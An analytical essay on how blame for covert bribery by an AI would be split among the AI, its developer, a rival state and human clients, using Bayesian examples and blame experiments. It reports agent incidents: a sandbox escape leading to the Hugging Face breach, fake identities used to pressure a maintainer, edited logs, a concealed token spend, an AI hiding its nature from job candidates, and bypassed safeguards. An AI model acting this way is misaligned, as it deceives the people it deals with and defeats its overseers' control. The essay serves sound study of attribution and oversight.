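# Blaming the developer or a rival state, rather than the AI, for covert bribery

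## What covert bribery by an AI would look like, and who could be blamed for it

Covert bribery means paying or rewarding people for improper help while hiding who is paying. Companies, governments and criminals have all done it, and an AI system that can write emails and spend money could in principle do it too. If the payments were discovered, people might blame the AI. They might instead blame the company that built it, another company or a foreign government, any of which might have paid nobody.

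A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developer and users did not intend. The developer, or lab, is the company that trained the system. The deployer, which may be a different company, puts the system to work. Attribution is the factual judgment of who carried out or directed an act. Blame is the moral judgment of who is at fault, and it can fall on several parties at once. People can easily attribute an act to one party and blame another. According to The Indian Express, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that companies should answer for harm their AI systems do, even if nobody at the company intended it. Someone who agrees with them can accept that an AI sent a bribe on its own and still blame the lab.

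### How software could come to pay people

The relevant systems are AI agents, which are language models with tools (a browser, an email account, perhaps a payment card) that work towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. The legal scholar Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can pay people only after a user gives it card details or a login. The agent can then message workers on a freelance platform, fill in the forms and release the payment.

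Most of a covert bribery scheme run by an AI would look ordinary to an outsider reviewing it afterwards. An AI agent has a goal that someone could help with, for example by voting a certain way or publishing something. The agent hires an intermediary by email, on terms any remote client might offer. The intermediary hires other people, and eventually someone with influence receives a fee for "advice" and does a favour. Nobody in between has met the client, but many legitimate clients are also known only by a name and a bank transfer.

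Krook is concerned with intermediaries who do not know that they are taking part in a crime. Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, a person who does not know the facts that make an act criminal may escape conviction, and the law treats the planner as the main offender. If the planner is an AI, there is no legal person to convict as the main offender. Bribery fits the doctrine only partly, because the aide or official who takes the money usually knows that something is wrong, though they may not know who is paying.

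The people in the chain might not notice that an AI was behind it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 paid tasks on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace built so that AI agents can hire people. Ninety-nine of the tasks (32.7%) had arrived through software connections instead of the ordinary web page. The site's data field for the type of poster read "human" on 300 of the 303, including all 99 of those, so a worker had no reliable way to tell. The researchers could not rule out a human operator behind any of the apparent agents either, because a person can also post through a software connection. Investigators of a bribery case would probably have the same difficulty.

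### What is on record

As of early October 2026, no public account appears to document an AI bribing a person or covertly paying one for improper help, either in a test or in the real world. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, since a well-hidden bribe would not be on record. The available evidence instead comes from behaviour that resembles bribery in some respect.

AI agents do hire and pay people lawfully. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, gave an agent named Luna a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, $100,000 and a credit card, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. Luna hired two shop workers as well as contractors and painters. Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported. Luna hid that it was an AI from people it was hiring,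 for an ordinary commercial reason and without anyone having told it to scheme. It kept its camera off in interviews and did not mention being an AI unless a candidate asked. When Andon Labs questioned this, Luna replied that saying so in the listing would confuse candidates and put good ones off (Claw Times quotes the exchange).

The evidence from RentAHuman is weaker than the headlines about it suggest. In February 2026 a man posted screenshots of a $100 payment for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid him. ITC.ua's *ИИ впервые заплатил человеку* (2026) treated this as the first documented case of its kind, but the payment wasn't covert, since the sign disclosed its source. A *Wired* reporter who offered himself for hire on the site earned nothing, and Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* recounts that two of the jobs he pursued turned out to be publicity for AI companies. Mehta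 and Deshkumar did find listings for plainly abusive work, such as impersonating someone or opening fraudulent accounts, on the site, where the median price was $25 per worker. They have direct evidence of humans misusing the site, but claim only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond what their users wanted.

Simulations come closer to corruption, though they involve no human targets. In a Harvard Business School test described in the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), 20 AI models each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. They were told to maximise profit and given no instruction either way about breaking rules. Agents refused refunds, invented company policies to justify the refusals and fixed prices with competitors, but the article mentions no bribes. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026)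 had agents play government institutions and used a separate model to grade the transcripts for corruption. Their grading scheme defines bribery as an exchange of value for favourable decisions or rule-breaking, but pools it with seven other offences, including fraud and nepotism, as "core corruption". The share of runs with at least one such offence ranged from none to 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, depending on how the simulated government divided power, while one small Qwen model reached 100% under every arrangement. The study has only 8 to 12 runs per arrangement and no separate figure for bribery, so it can't be used to estimate how often these models would offer a bribe.

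In June 2026, an OpenAI research model spent tokens that did not belong to it. It needed them for a task on a test version of the Ethereum network, so it searched for funded wallets, found one with enough, and reasoned briefly about whether taking the tokens was ethical before spending them. It left their source out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this only on 25 September, about three months later, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. The tokens had no monetary value and nobody was paid, so the case is more relevant to concealment and slow detection than to bribery.

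The closest social parallel to covert bribery involved no money. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

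In the most serious sequence, which lasted 34.5 hours according to The Decoder, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where a human maintainer has to approve changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

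The Mythos 5 agent needed a person's approval, hid what it was and pressured the person to get it. If it had offered money instead, this would have been an attempted bribe. The kind of vigilance that stopped the agent would probably catch fewer bribes, because a maintainer badgered by strangers has reason to refuse and warn others, while someone who has taken money has a reason to keep quiet.

AISI's own caveats are substantial. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI cannot say with confidence when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent was also still working on the task AISI had set, and only its method was unintended.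 Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of the recent incidents generally, including the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and they see little evidence so far of agents with persistent goals of their own. A misaligned AI that kept a circle of paid helpers for months, for its own ends, would go well beyond anything on record.

### A hypothetical case and four explanations

Suppose a small policy consultancy has paid several legislative aides, a journalist and a union official over a year. The aides slowed down a bill on AI oversight, the journalist wrote sceptical pieces about it, and the union official dropped his support for it. A newspaper obtains the bank records. The consultancy's director insists that she was working for an investors' group, which she knew only through email. Investigators then establish that the instructions came from accounts at an AI lab and that the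 money came through a shell company (a firm with no business of its own, used mainly to hold or move money) in a rival state, but they cannot tell from this who decided to pay.

On the autonomous-AI reading, the AI chose to pay the bribes without human direction. The lab accounts appear because the AI runs on the lab's systems, and the shell company appears because the AI, or someone it hired, found it convenient. The AISI incident makes this easier to believe than it was a year earlier. Even if this reading were true, its great weakness in public is that many people would first hear it from the lab, which has the most to gain from it. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist whom The Indian Express interviewed, argues that companies call their systems autonomous and surprising when a harm is spectacular, and mere tools when it is mundane. She says both descriptions move responsibility away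 from the company, and calls this "responsibility laundering".

On the developer reading, the lab's managers or staff directed the bribes. People can accept this without believing much that is new. Firms have bribed officials before, the bill would have constrained the lab, and the evidence includes the lab's accounts. Someone who holds this view can dismiss the foreign shell company as cover.

On the rival-state reading, a foreign government directed the bribes and used the AI as a tool. This has a precedent in espionage. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code product against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*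 (2026). A foreign state could therefore be behind the bribes even if they were traced to accounts at a lab. An outsider may not need an account at all, since Krook also lists prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an agent will read, among the ways an agent could end up organising a crime.

Some other human client, such as a lobby group, an investor or a competitor of the lab, might have misused the AI without ever ordering a bribe. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which people cheated more when they could delegate to an AI, especially when they only had to set a high-level goal. A client could ask for the bill to be delayed and take no interest in how. It would then be hard to say whether the client or the AI did the bribing. The security executive Loris Degioanni, quoted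 in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, says of agents in general that humans choose the goal and supply the tools, and the agent picks the route. These explanations can also combine. For example, a foreign agency might have set the agent a lawful lobbying task that the agent then exceeded.

The law may lead people to favour explanations that blame a human, because accepting that an AI acted on its own might mean accepting that nobody will go to prison for the bribery. Krook examined twenty combinations of actor and scenario and, by Help Net Security's count, found direct criminal liability under existing doctrine in only one, where a user deliberately gets round a model's safeguards to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on what the person knew or intended, and in the remaining nine there is none. The liability gap is widest where a misaligned agent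 acted or where many agents passed work along.

### Why a disputed culprit could divide people

If everyone accepted that the AI had acted on its own, groups that normally oppose one another would have a selfish reason to support the same remedy. An AI that can bribe a legislative aide can presumably also bribe someone in the other party, a competing lab or the rival state's ministries. A remedy is what a group demands after the bribery is exposed, such as a fine, sanctions or shutting the AI down. Unified opposition here means that enough groups back the same action against the AI for that action to succeed, even if they don't trust each other or agree about anything else.

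What people demand depends on whom they blame. Those who blame the developer want prosecutions and fines, and may not mind if a competitor's very similar system keeps running. Those who blame the rival state want sanctions, and some will treat their own country's labs as allies rather than suspects and want them to move faster. Those who blame a client want that client taken to court. The AI could stay in service in all of these cases. The Indian Express notes a milder version of this in the response to the real incidents of 2026, where blaming weak containment leads to calls for better security, and the case for slowing development becomes much stronger only with evidence that systems defeated serious attempts at control. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did call for a slowdown, their agreement aroused suspicion about their motives because they so often oppose one another.

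The AI need not have planned any of this. The shell company could have been the cheapest way to move money, and the quarrel an accident, although formal models of divide-and-rule also cover the case where someone provokes the quarrel on purpose. People who disagree about the culprit can sometimes still act together. Those who blame the lab and those who blame the rival state could both want the system switched off while investigators work, and if enough of them did, they would succeed without settling who was guilty. Agreeing on the culprit does not guarantee success either, because some groups may depend on the AI for their income or defence and be unwilling to lose it. Much therefore depends on whether each camp would accept shutting down the AI as a remedy.

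## How investigators and the public would infer who was behind the payments

Nothing investigators have found in the consultancy case proves who decided to pay. They can still ask how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation, and adjust their confidence accordingly. Bayes' rule is the formula for doing this consistently. Few people following a scandal will do the calculation, but the formula shows which facts should change their minds and roughly by how much.

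### The consultancy case in numbers

Take an explanation H and a piece of evidence E. Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the explanation before the evidence came in, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the chance of finding this evidence if the explanation is true. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the explanations, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to 100%.

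The probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose an investigator knows about the shell company but not yet about the lab's accounts. She starts by assigning a 35% probability to the rival state, 30% to some other human client, 25% to the developer and 10% to the AI acting alone. She considers the rival state most likely because of the shell company, and the AI least likely because nobody has documented a case of an AI bribing anyone.

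Her team then traces the payments to accounts at the lab. She puts the likelihood of such a trail at 0.5 if the lab's managers ordered the bribes, because managers with something to hide would try to keep their own accounts out of it. She puts it at 0.1 for a foreign government and 0.2 for an outside client, since both would more probably have used accounts elsewhere. She puts it at 0.6 for an AI acting alone, which runs on the lab's systems and might well use whatever accounts it could reach there.

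| Explanation | Before | Likelihood of the trail | Before × likelihood | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 45% |
| Rival state | 35% | 0.1 | 0.035 | 12.5% |
| Other human client | 30% | 0.2 | 0.060 | 21% |
| AI alone | 10% | 0.6 | 0.060 | 21% |

The trail fits the explanation that the AI acted on its own better than any other, and the probability of that explanation doubles to about one in five. The developer is still much more likely to be responsible, because its probability started at 25% and the trail fits its guilt almost as well. People will overrate the AI's guilt if they consider only how well the evidence fits, but focusing only on the leading suspect would lead them to miss how much more likely the AI's guilt has become.

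Proof that an AI wrote the emails to the consultancy would barely change these figures, because all four explanations involve an AI doing the work and that evidence is therefore likely under each of them. Readers can easily miss this when a headline says that "an AI" carried something out.

### What the developer's own statement is worth

Now suppose the lab announces that its AI acted alone. A shorter form of the rule compares two explanations by multiplying the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods. After the account trail, the odds of developer to AI are 0.125 to 0.06, or about 2.1 to 1. An innocent lab whose AI had gone astray would very probably make this announcement, say with a likelihood of 0.9. A guilty lab also has good reason to make it. If its likelihood is also 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2.1 to 1. In that case the announcement, even if true, doesn't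 help the public tell whether the developer or the AI is guilty.

The statement can even increase suspicion of the lab. If a foreign agency or a client had misused the system, the lab would more likely have complained of misuse, so the probability that it would blame the AI alone might be only 0.3. Its announcement then makes the rival state and the client less likely explanations, and the probability they lose is divided between the AI and the developer in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The AI rises to about 28% and the developer to about 58%.

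A lab's denial is evidence of its innocence only if a guilty lab would be less willing than an innocent one to make it. A press release alone doesn't meet this condition. A lab comes much closer if it gives outside examiners its full records before anyone there has had time to go through them, because that would be a serious risk for a guilty lab.

This example leaves the statement aside and assumes that independent examiners get the logs, including the prompts the agent received, its calls to email and payment tools, and the records of who signed in to the accounts. The examiners confirm that the logs are genuine and find no human instruction to bribe anyone. The assumed likelihood of this finding is 0.8 if the AI acted alone and 0.05 under each of the human explanations. Updating the last column of the table with this finding raises the probability that the AI acted alone to about 81%,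 and lowers the probability to about 11% for the developer, 5% for the client and 3% for the rival state.

The 0.05 covers the ways a guilty human could have left no trace. A manager might have given the order through a system that nobody logged, or trained the model to favour the company's interests so strongly that no order was needed. The agent might also have altered the log. In the AISI exercise, one agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so investigators should trust a log much less if the agent could write to it.

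Two people can agree on every fact about the logs and still disagree about the culprit. Someone who initially gave the AI alone 1%, and scaled up the other three explanations to match, ends at about 28% for the AI and 41% for the developer. Someone who started at the investigator's 10%, but thinks a guilty lab could have doctored the logs and fooled the examiners, might give the finding a likelihood of 0.8 under the developer explanation too, and so end at about 65% for the developer and 31% for the AI. Neither is reasoning badly, but to accept that the AI acted alone, the first would need more evidence than an ordinary investigation is likely to produce, and the second would need examiners they trust.

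This calculation can also make an investigator overconfident, because multiplying likelihoods is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the account trail and the logs both come from the lab's own servers, one act of tampering could corrupt both, so together they should count for less than they would if they were independent.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, suffered a break-in in July 2026. It quickly learned that an AI agent was responsible, but found out whose agent it was only after sharing information with the company that had been running it.

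OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of roughly 900 tests of whether an AI can turn a known software bug into a working attack. According to OpenAI (2026), the tests ran in an isolated environment, without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing risky cyber activity. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI wrote that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on an improvised message board that other agents could read.

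On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers leak confidential information when they processed it. Other agents copied and extended the method. By 13 July the agents had run their own code on 41 of the platform's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end" and that it did not know which language model powered the system. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an openly downloadable one without restrictions. In a later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026),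 the company counted about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, and it had deciphered most of the encrypted ones. Hugging Face could therefore reconstruct in detail what the intruder did without knowing who was running it.

OpenAI's monitoring had flagged odd activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, apparently unaware that its own models had carried out the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates this contact to 16 July.

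Investigators linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. While following up a new alert from the day before, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, five days after the disclosure.

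This is strong evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have been very unlikely to leave the same credentials, the same storage account and an OpenAI server name. It also came partly from the victim, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI alone. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that the two companies' early public accounts differed. OpenAI wrote of stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face wrote of a malicious dataset. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents used exposed credentials to get into the platform and malicious datasets to get further, which largely resolves the conflict. In a bribery scandal, a mismatch like this could cause weeks of suspicion before anyone resolved it.

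### Whom people suspected in the five days

Nobody seems to have published an accusation against a named company or country between 16 and 21 July. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* mentions "days of speculation" but names no suspects. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. It mentions nation-state hackers and cybercriminals only as groups starting to build such tools. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the model behind the attack was unknown. Hugging Face used the Chinese model in the headline to analyse the attack, after commercial models had refused to handle the malicious code.

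Writers did assume that the culprit was a hostile person. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, wrote of attackers who had breached the platform "using" an AI agent, and Hugging Face itself wrote of an attacker and the attacker's agents. In ordinary security writing "attacker" can mean whatever is attacking, so the word alone proves little. Still, people discussed which tool a hostile person had used. Greyling, in *Hugging Face & OpenAI Security Incident*, recalled afterwards that the question had been whether the agents ran on open-source models or whether someone had hacked a commercial provider, which left out the possibility that a company's own test had gone wrong.

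Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, may have come closer. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying he had suspected a "frontier lab", one of the companies that build the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated. But he said this only after OpenAI had come forward, and people tend to remember their guesses as better than they were.

Five days is too short to show how the public would behave if no culprit were identified for months. Most readers also had little at stake, as Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models and the story was still largely confined to the technology and business press. Political arguments about the intrusion came later. The episode does show that informed people kept looking for the human who had sent the AI, even after being told that it had carried out the intrusion from start to finish.

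### How an admission differs from a denial

People largely accepted OpenAI's account of the intrusion, but they might not accept a similar account of bribery. OpenAI said that its models had broken into another company, which was embarrassing and legally risky to admit. A company with no part in the attack would have had almost no reason to say this, so the statement was good evidence that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI also said that nobody had meant it to happen. That claim was weaker evidence because it helped OpenAI, and a company that had ordered the intrusion would have said the same.

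The second claim became credible mainly because of what the victim had seen. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agent had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. As the victim, Hugging Face had no obvious reason to excuse OpenAI, although the two companies were by then working together on the investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later examined the agents' behaviour separately.

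In the consultancy case, the bank records and account trail would have connected the bribes to the lab before it said anything. The lab could no longer earn trust by volunteering the embarrassing part, and would have only the convenient part left to announce. There would also be no victim like Hugging Face, with thousands of log entries it was willing to share. The people who know most about a bribe are those who took the money, and they have reasons to distort the story. An aide might claim that a machine had fooled him, because that sounds better than having knowingly worked for a foreign government. The director might insist that her investors' group was real because she would rather have had a human client than none.

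Bribery would probably also leave less evidence than hacking. An agent probing a server leaves thousands of traces over a weekend. One that runs a bribery scheme might send a few hundred polite emails in a year, and the incriminating agreement might be made in an unrecorded conversation between two people. The shell company's bank would be in a rival state, where officials might refuse to cooperate or might supply documents that nobody else believed.

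A developer may not realize at first that its own AI was responsible. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI understood its role only after the victim's disclosure. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but would not specify them, and the company's own report agrees that it learned of its role only after the disclosure. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), another Reuters story, cites researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May, before the July attack. OpenAI's August report does describe agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but says the company has no evidence linking this to the incident that Hugging Face disclosed.

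A lab could therefore sincerely deny any part in a bribery scheme and have to withdraw the denial a week later. To the public, it would look as if the lab had been caught lying. The lab would most need to be believed when it next said that the AI had acted alone, but by then it would already have issued a false denial.

### When the lab names a foreign government

Anthropic faced a different attribution problem with the Claude Code espionage campaign, which it disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It detected the activity in mid-September, called the group behind it GTG-1002, and stated with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic reported that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded and that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. It also found that Claude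 often overstated its results and sometimes made up data, such as login details that didn't work.

GTG-1002 differs from the OpenAI case in who gave the agent its goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a legitimate test to complete and came up with the break-in themselves. In GTG-1002, according to Anthropic, people chose the targets and directed Claude at them under false pretences. The two operations could look much the same to a victim because an AI carried out most of the steps in both. Investigators could tell them apart only from a record of the instructions, which the lab holds.

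Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. The report did not give the evidence for naming China. It also lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses or file signatures) that let other defenders check their own systems for the same intruder. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission and noted that the attackers had relied on well-known open-source tools. Dan Tentler, another security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those promoting such studies of frightening people so that regulators would act against open-source models.

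These objections weaken different parts of the report. Tentler's concerns how autonomous the AI was, and even if it were right, the attribution to a Chinese group would stand. The missing technical evidence makes the claims about autonomy and attribution harder to verify, but doesn't show that either is false. LeCun's objection concerns Anthropic's motive, on which the evidence is mixed. Admitting that spies had misused its product was awkward for a company that sells itself on safety, but the story also advertised how capable the product was and fitted the company's warnings about AI risk. Nobody appears to have produced evidence that some other group was responsible.

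In the consultancy case, a lab that said "a foreign government used our system" would have even less chance of being believed, because the statement is self-serving. It would clear the lab's managers of ordering the bribes and its AI of acting alone, which is arguably the more damaging finding for a company that wants to keep selling the system. A lab that had bribed the aides could blame either its AI or a foreign government, depending on which fitted the other evidence better. With a shell company in the rival state, it would be easier to blame the foreign government.

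### Why bribery raises the question of who benefits

The intruder at Hugging Face was after test answers, which are very useful to a model taking the test but almost no use to a thief. Once investigators knew this, the choice of target was evidence that the intruder was an AI that had escaped from a test. It also made an accident plausible, since OpenAI gained nothing obvious from the break-in.

Bribes are harder to see as an accident, because someone had to choose the aides, keep the payments secret and carry on for a year. The favours are also ones that humans want. A reader who learns that legislative aides took money to slow down a bill on AI oversight will ask who wanted it slowed, and will quickly think of the lab, its investors, or a competitor that the bill would also have covered. A rival state is a less obvious suspect, because strict oversight might have held its competitors back,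 though the state might also have welcomed the disorder.

The AI benefits too, if the bill would have let regulators inspect it or switch it off. A misaligned AI and a cynical lab would then have picked the same bill, so the choice of bill should leave the odds at 2.1 to 1 that the developer was responsible, as they were after the account trail. But many people are not used to thinking of software as having something to gain. Suppose a reader gives the choice of bill a likelihood of 0.6 if the developer was behind the payments and only 0.05 if the AI was. The odds that it was the developer rise to 25 to 1. Even after the independently checked logs, which are evidence for the AI's responsibility by 16 to 1, the developer would still seem slightly more likely to be responsible.

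A single payment could help investigators more than a year of bribes over legislation if it bought something the AI would obviously want but the human suspects would have little reason to. This would be the case if the consultancy had also paid a data-centre technician to keep a hidden copy of the model running where neither the lab nor anyone else could use it. An AI that bought only what some human group also wanted would leave no evidence of this kind, whether or not it had planned to avoid it.

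## How people divide blame between an AI and the humans behind it

If investigators established that the AI in the consultancy case had acted alone, people would still have to decide whether to blame the AI, the lab that trained it, the director who passed the money on, or all three.

Researchers mostly study how people divide blame by having participants read vignettes, or short invented stories, and rate how much blame each character deserves. If a second group reads the same story with one detail changed, any difference in the ratings probably comes from that detail. No published experiment appears to have used a story about an AI that bribes people. The closest ones involve bank theft, sabotage at work and accidents, so they are a better guide to how people assign blame in general than to how much blame a bribing AI would get.

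### An AI that robs a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments about an AI that steals money. In the basic story, a user asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly" without mentioning crime. The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, causing millions of dollars in losses.

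In Study 1, 50 participants rated the AI and Henry on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 for blame and Henry 45. They also saw the AI as the greater cause of the theft (80 versus 42) and as better able to foresee it (68 versus 38). In explaining their answers, they most often mentioned intention and foreseeability.

Study 2 had about 160 new participants and varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Henry asked only for money, as in Study 1, participants rated his blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. When he explicitly ordered the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank, his rating rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. The AI carried out the hack in both versions, so participants were mainly responding to who had chosen the crime.

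Another version of the story comes closest to a misaligned AI. Henry asks for nothing, but tells the AI that he hopes to fund a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and robs the bank. Participants rated its blame at 73, almost the same as for an AI that had chosen illegal means to a goal Henry had set. They did not consider the AI that sought power for itself more blameworthy, though it is arguably more dangerous. They also gave Henry 49, although he had only talked about his plans. People might therefore also put considerable blame on a human who had innocent dealings with a bribing AI.

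### People who carry out an AI's plan

Unlike hacking, bribery is something an AI can't do without people. Someone has to accept the money, and in the consultancy case someone also had to hand it over. Carro and Lagnado's Study 3, with 160 participants, swapped the roles of human and AI. A rogue AI told Henry to get money by breaking into the bank, and Henry did the hacking. Participants rated Henry's blame at 87 and the AI's at 57, even though the crime was the AI's idea. When the AI told him only to make money quickly and he came up with the hacking, the ratings were 94 for Henry and 26 for the AI.

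A vague request reduced the blame on whoever made it. Henry's blame was 37 points lower when he gave the AI a loose goal instead of an order, and the AI's was 31 points lower when the roles were reversed. If the AI in the consultancy case had asked only for the bill to be delayed, and the director had thought of paying the aides, people might blame her far more than the AI. An AI could benefit from this effect without intending it, since clients often leave the details to a consultant.

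The comparison is imperfect, because Henry knew he was robbing a bank and the AI in the story doesn't pretend to be someone else. A director who believed her investors' group was real would presumably get less blame than Henry did. The aides would have more trouble making that excuse, since they took money for favours no matter who was paying.

### Adding a careless developer

None of these stories mentions the company that built the AI. In Study 4, Carro and Lagnado added the company to the story in two ways, again with about 160 participants. In one story, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and the company released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had failed to test the system properly. The table compares average blame in these two stories with average blame in the matching stories from Study 2.

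| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer had not tested properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When Henry ordered the crime, the developer scored 78 for blame and nobody else's score fell, so total blame rose from about 134 to 215. This could not happen if people had a fixed amount of blame to hand out. They can blame a company heavily without blaming its AI any less.

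When the AI chose the crime, the result was less clear. Henry's blame fell from 50 to 36, even though the new story gave people another reason to criticise him, because he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, a difference that could easily be chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for that contrast is fairly weak. They compared different groups of people from separate experiments, and their test of whether the developer's presence affected Henry and the AI differently found no significant effect on blame. Individual answers varied enough that the AI's blame could really have fallen by as much as about 15 points, which would still leave it close to 60.

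The developers in these stories were careless, but nobody at the company wanted a bank robbed. People who believe that the lab's managers directed the bribes are accusing them of something worse, and in none of the stories does a developer give the order. In the closest story, Henry gives the order, and the AI received about a third less blame than when it chose the crime itself. Blaming the lab for negligence would therefore probably leave most of the AI's blame in place, while believing that the lab ordered the bribes would remove more of it. The same would presumably apply to an order from a foreign government.

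*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared harm by human drivers and soldiers with the same harm by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. Participants blamed a human driver more than someone who merely used an autonomous car. They blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more when the human was less involved in the harm or knew less about the programming behind it. An AI that bribes people for its own purposes has no user in the ordinary sense, so the few humans left to blame would include those at the lab, especially its executives, and those who handled the money.

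Some evidence points to a trade-off between blaming humans and blaming machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the third study, the more blame people gave one of them, the less they gave the other, regardless of which was the machine. This counts against the idea that people judge each party in isolation, but it's compatible with Carro and Lagnado's totals, because ten more points of blame for one party might reduce another's by only two or three. Meier and colleagues also studied agents working side by side, whereas a lab and its AI are more like a maker and its product, and a fault in the product can be a reason to blame the maker too.

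### How shares and single answers hide blame for the AI

In many polls and courts, people must divide blame into shares of a total or name the one party most at fault, rather than rate each party separately. This can make the same opinions look quite different.

Dividing each rating in the last two rows of the table by its row's total gives each party's share of the blame. The AI has 60% of the blame without the developer and 37% with the developer, who has the largest share at 44%. The AI's actual rating fell by only about five points, but the drop in its share makes it seem largely excused. If people with these average opinions had to name one culprit, they would all name the developer, and the results would not show that they had also rated the AI's blame at 68.

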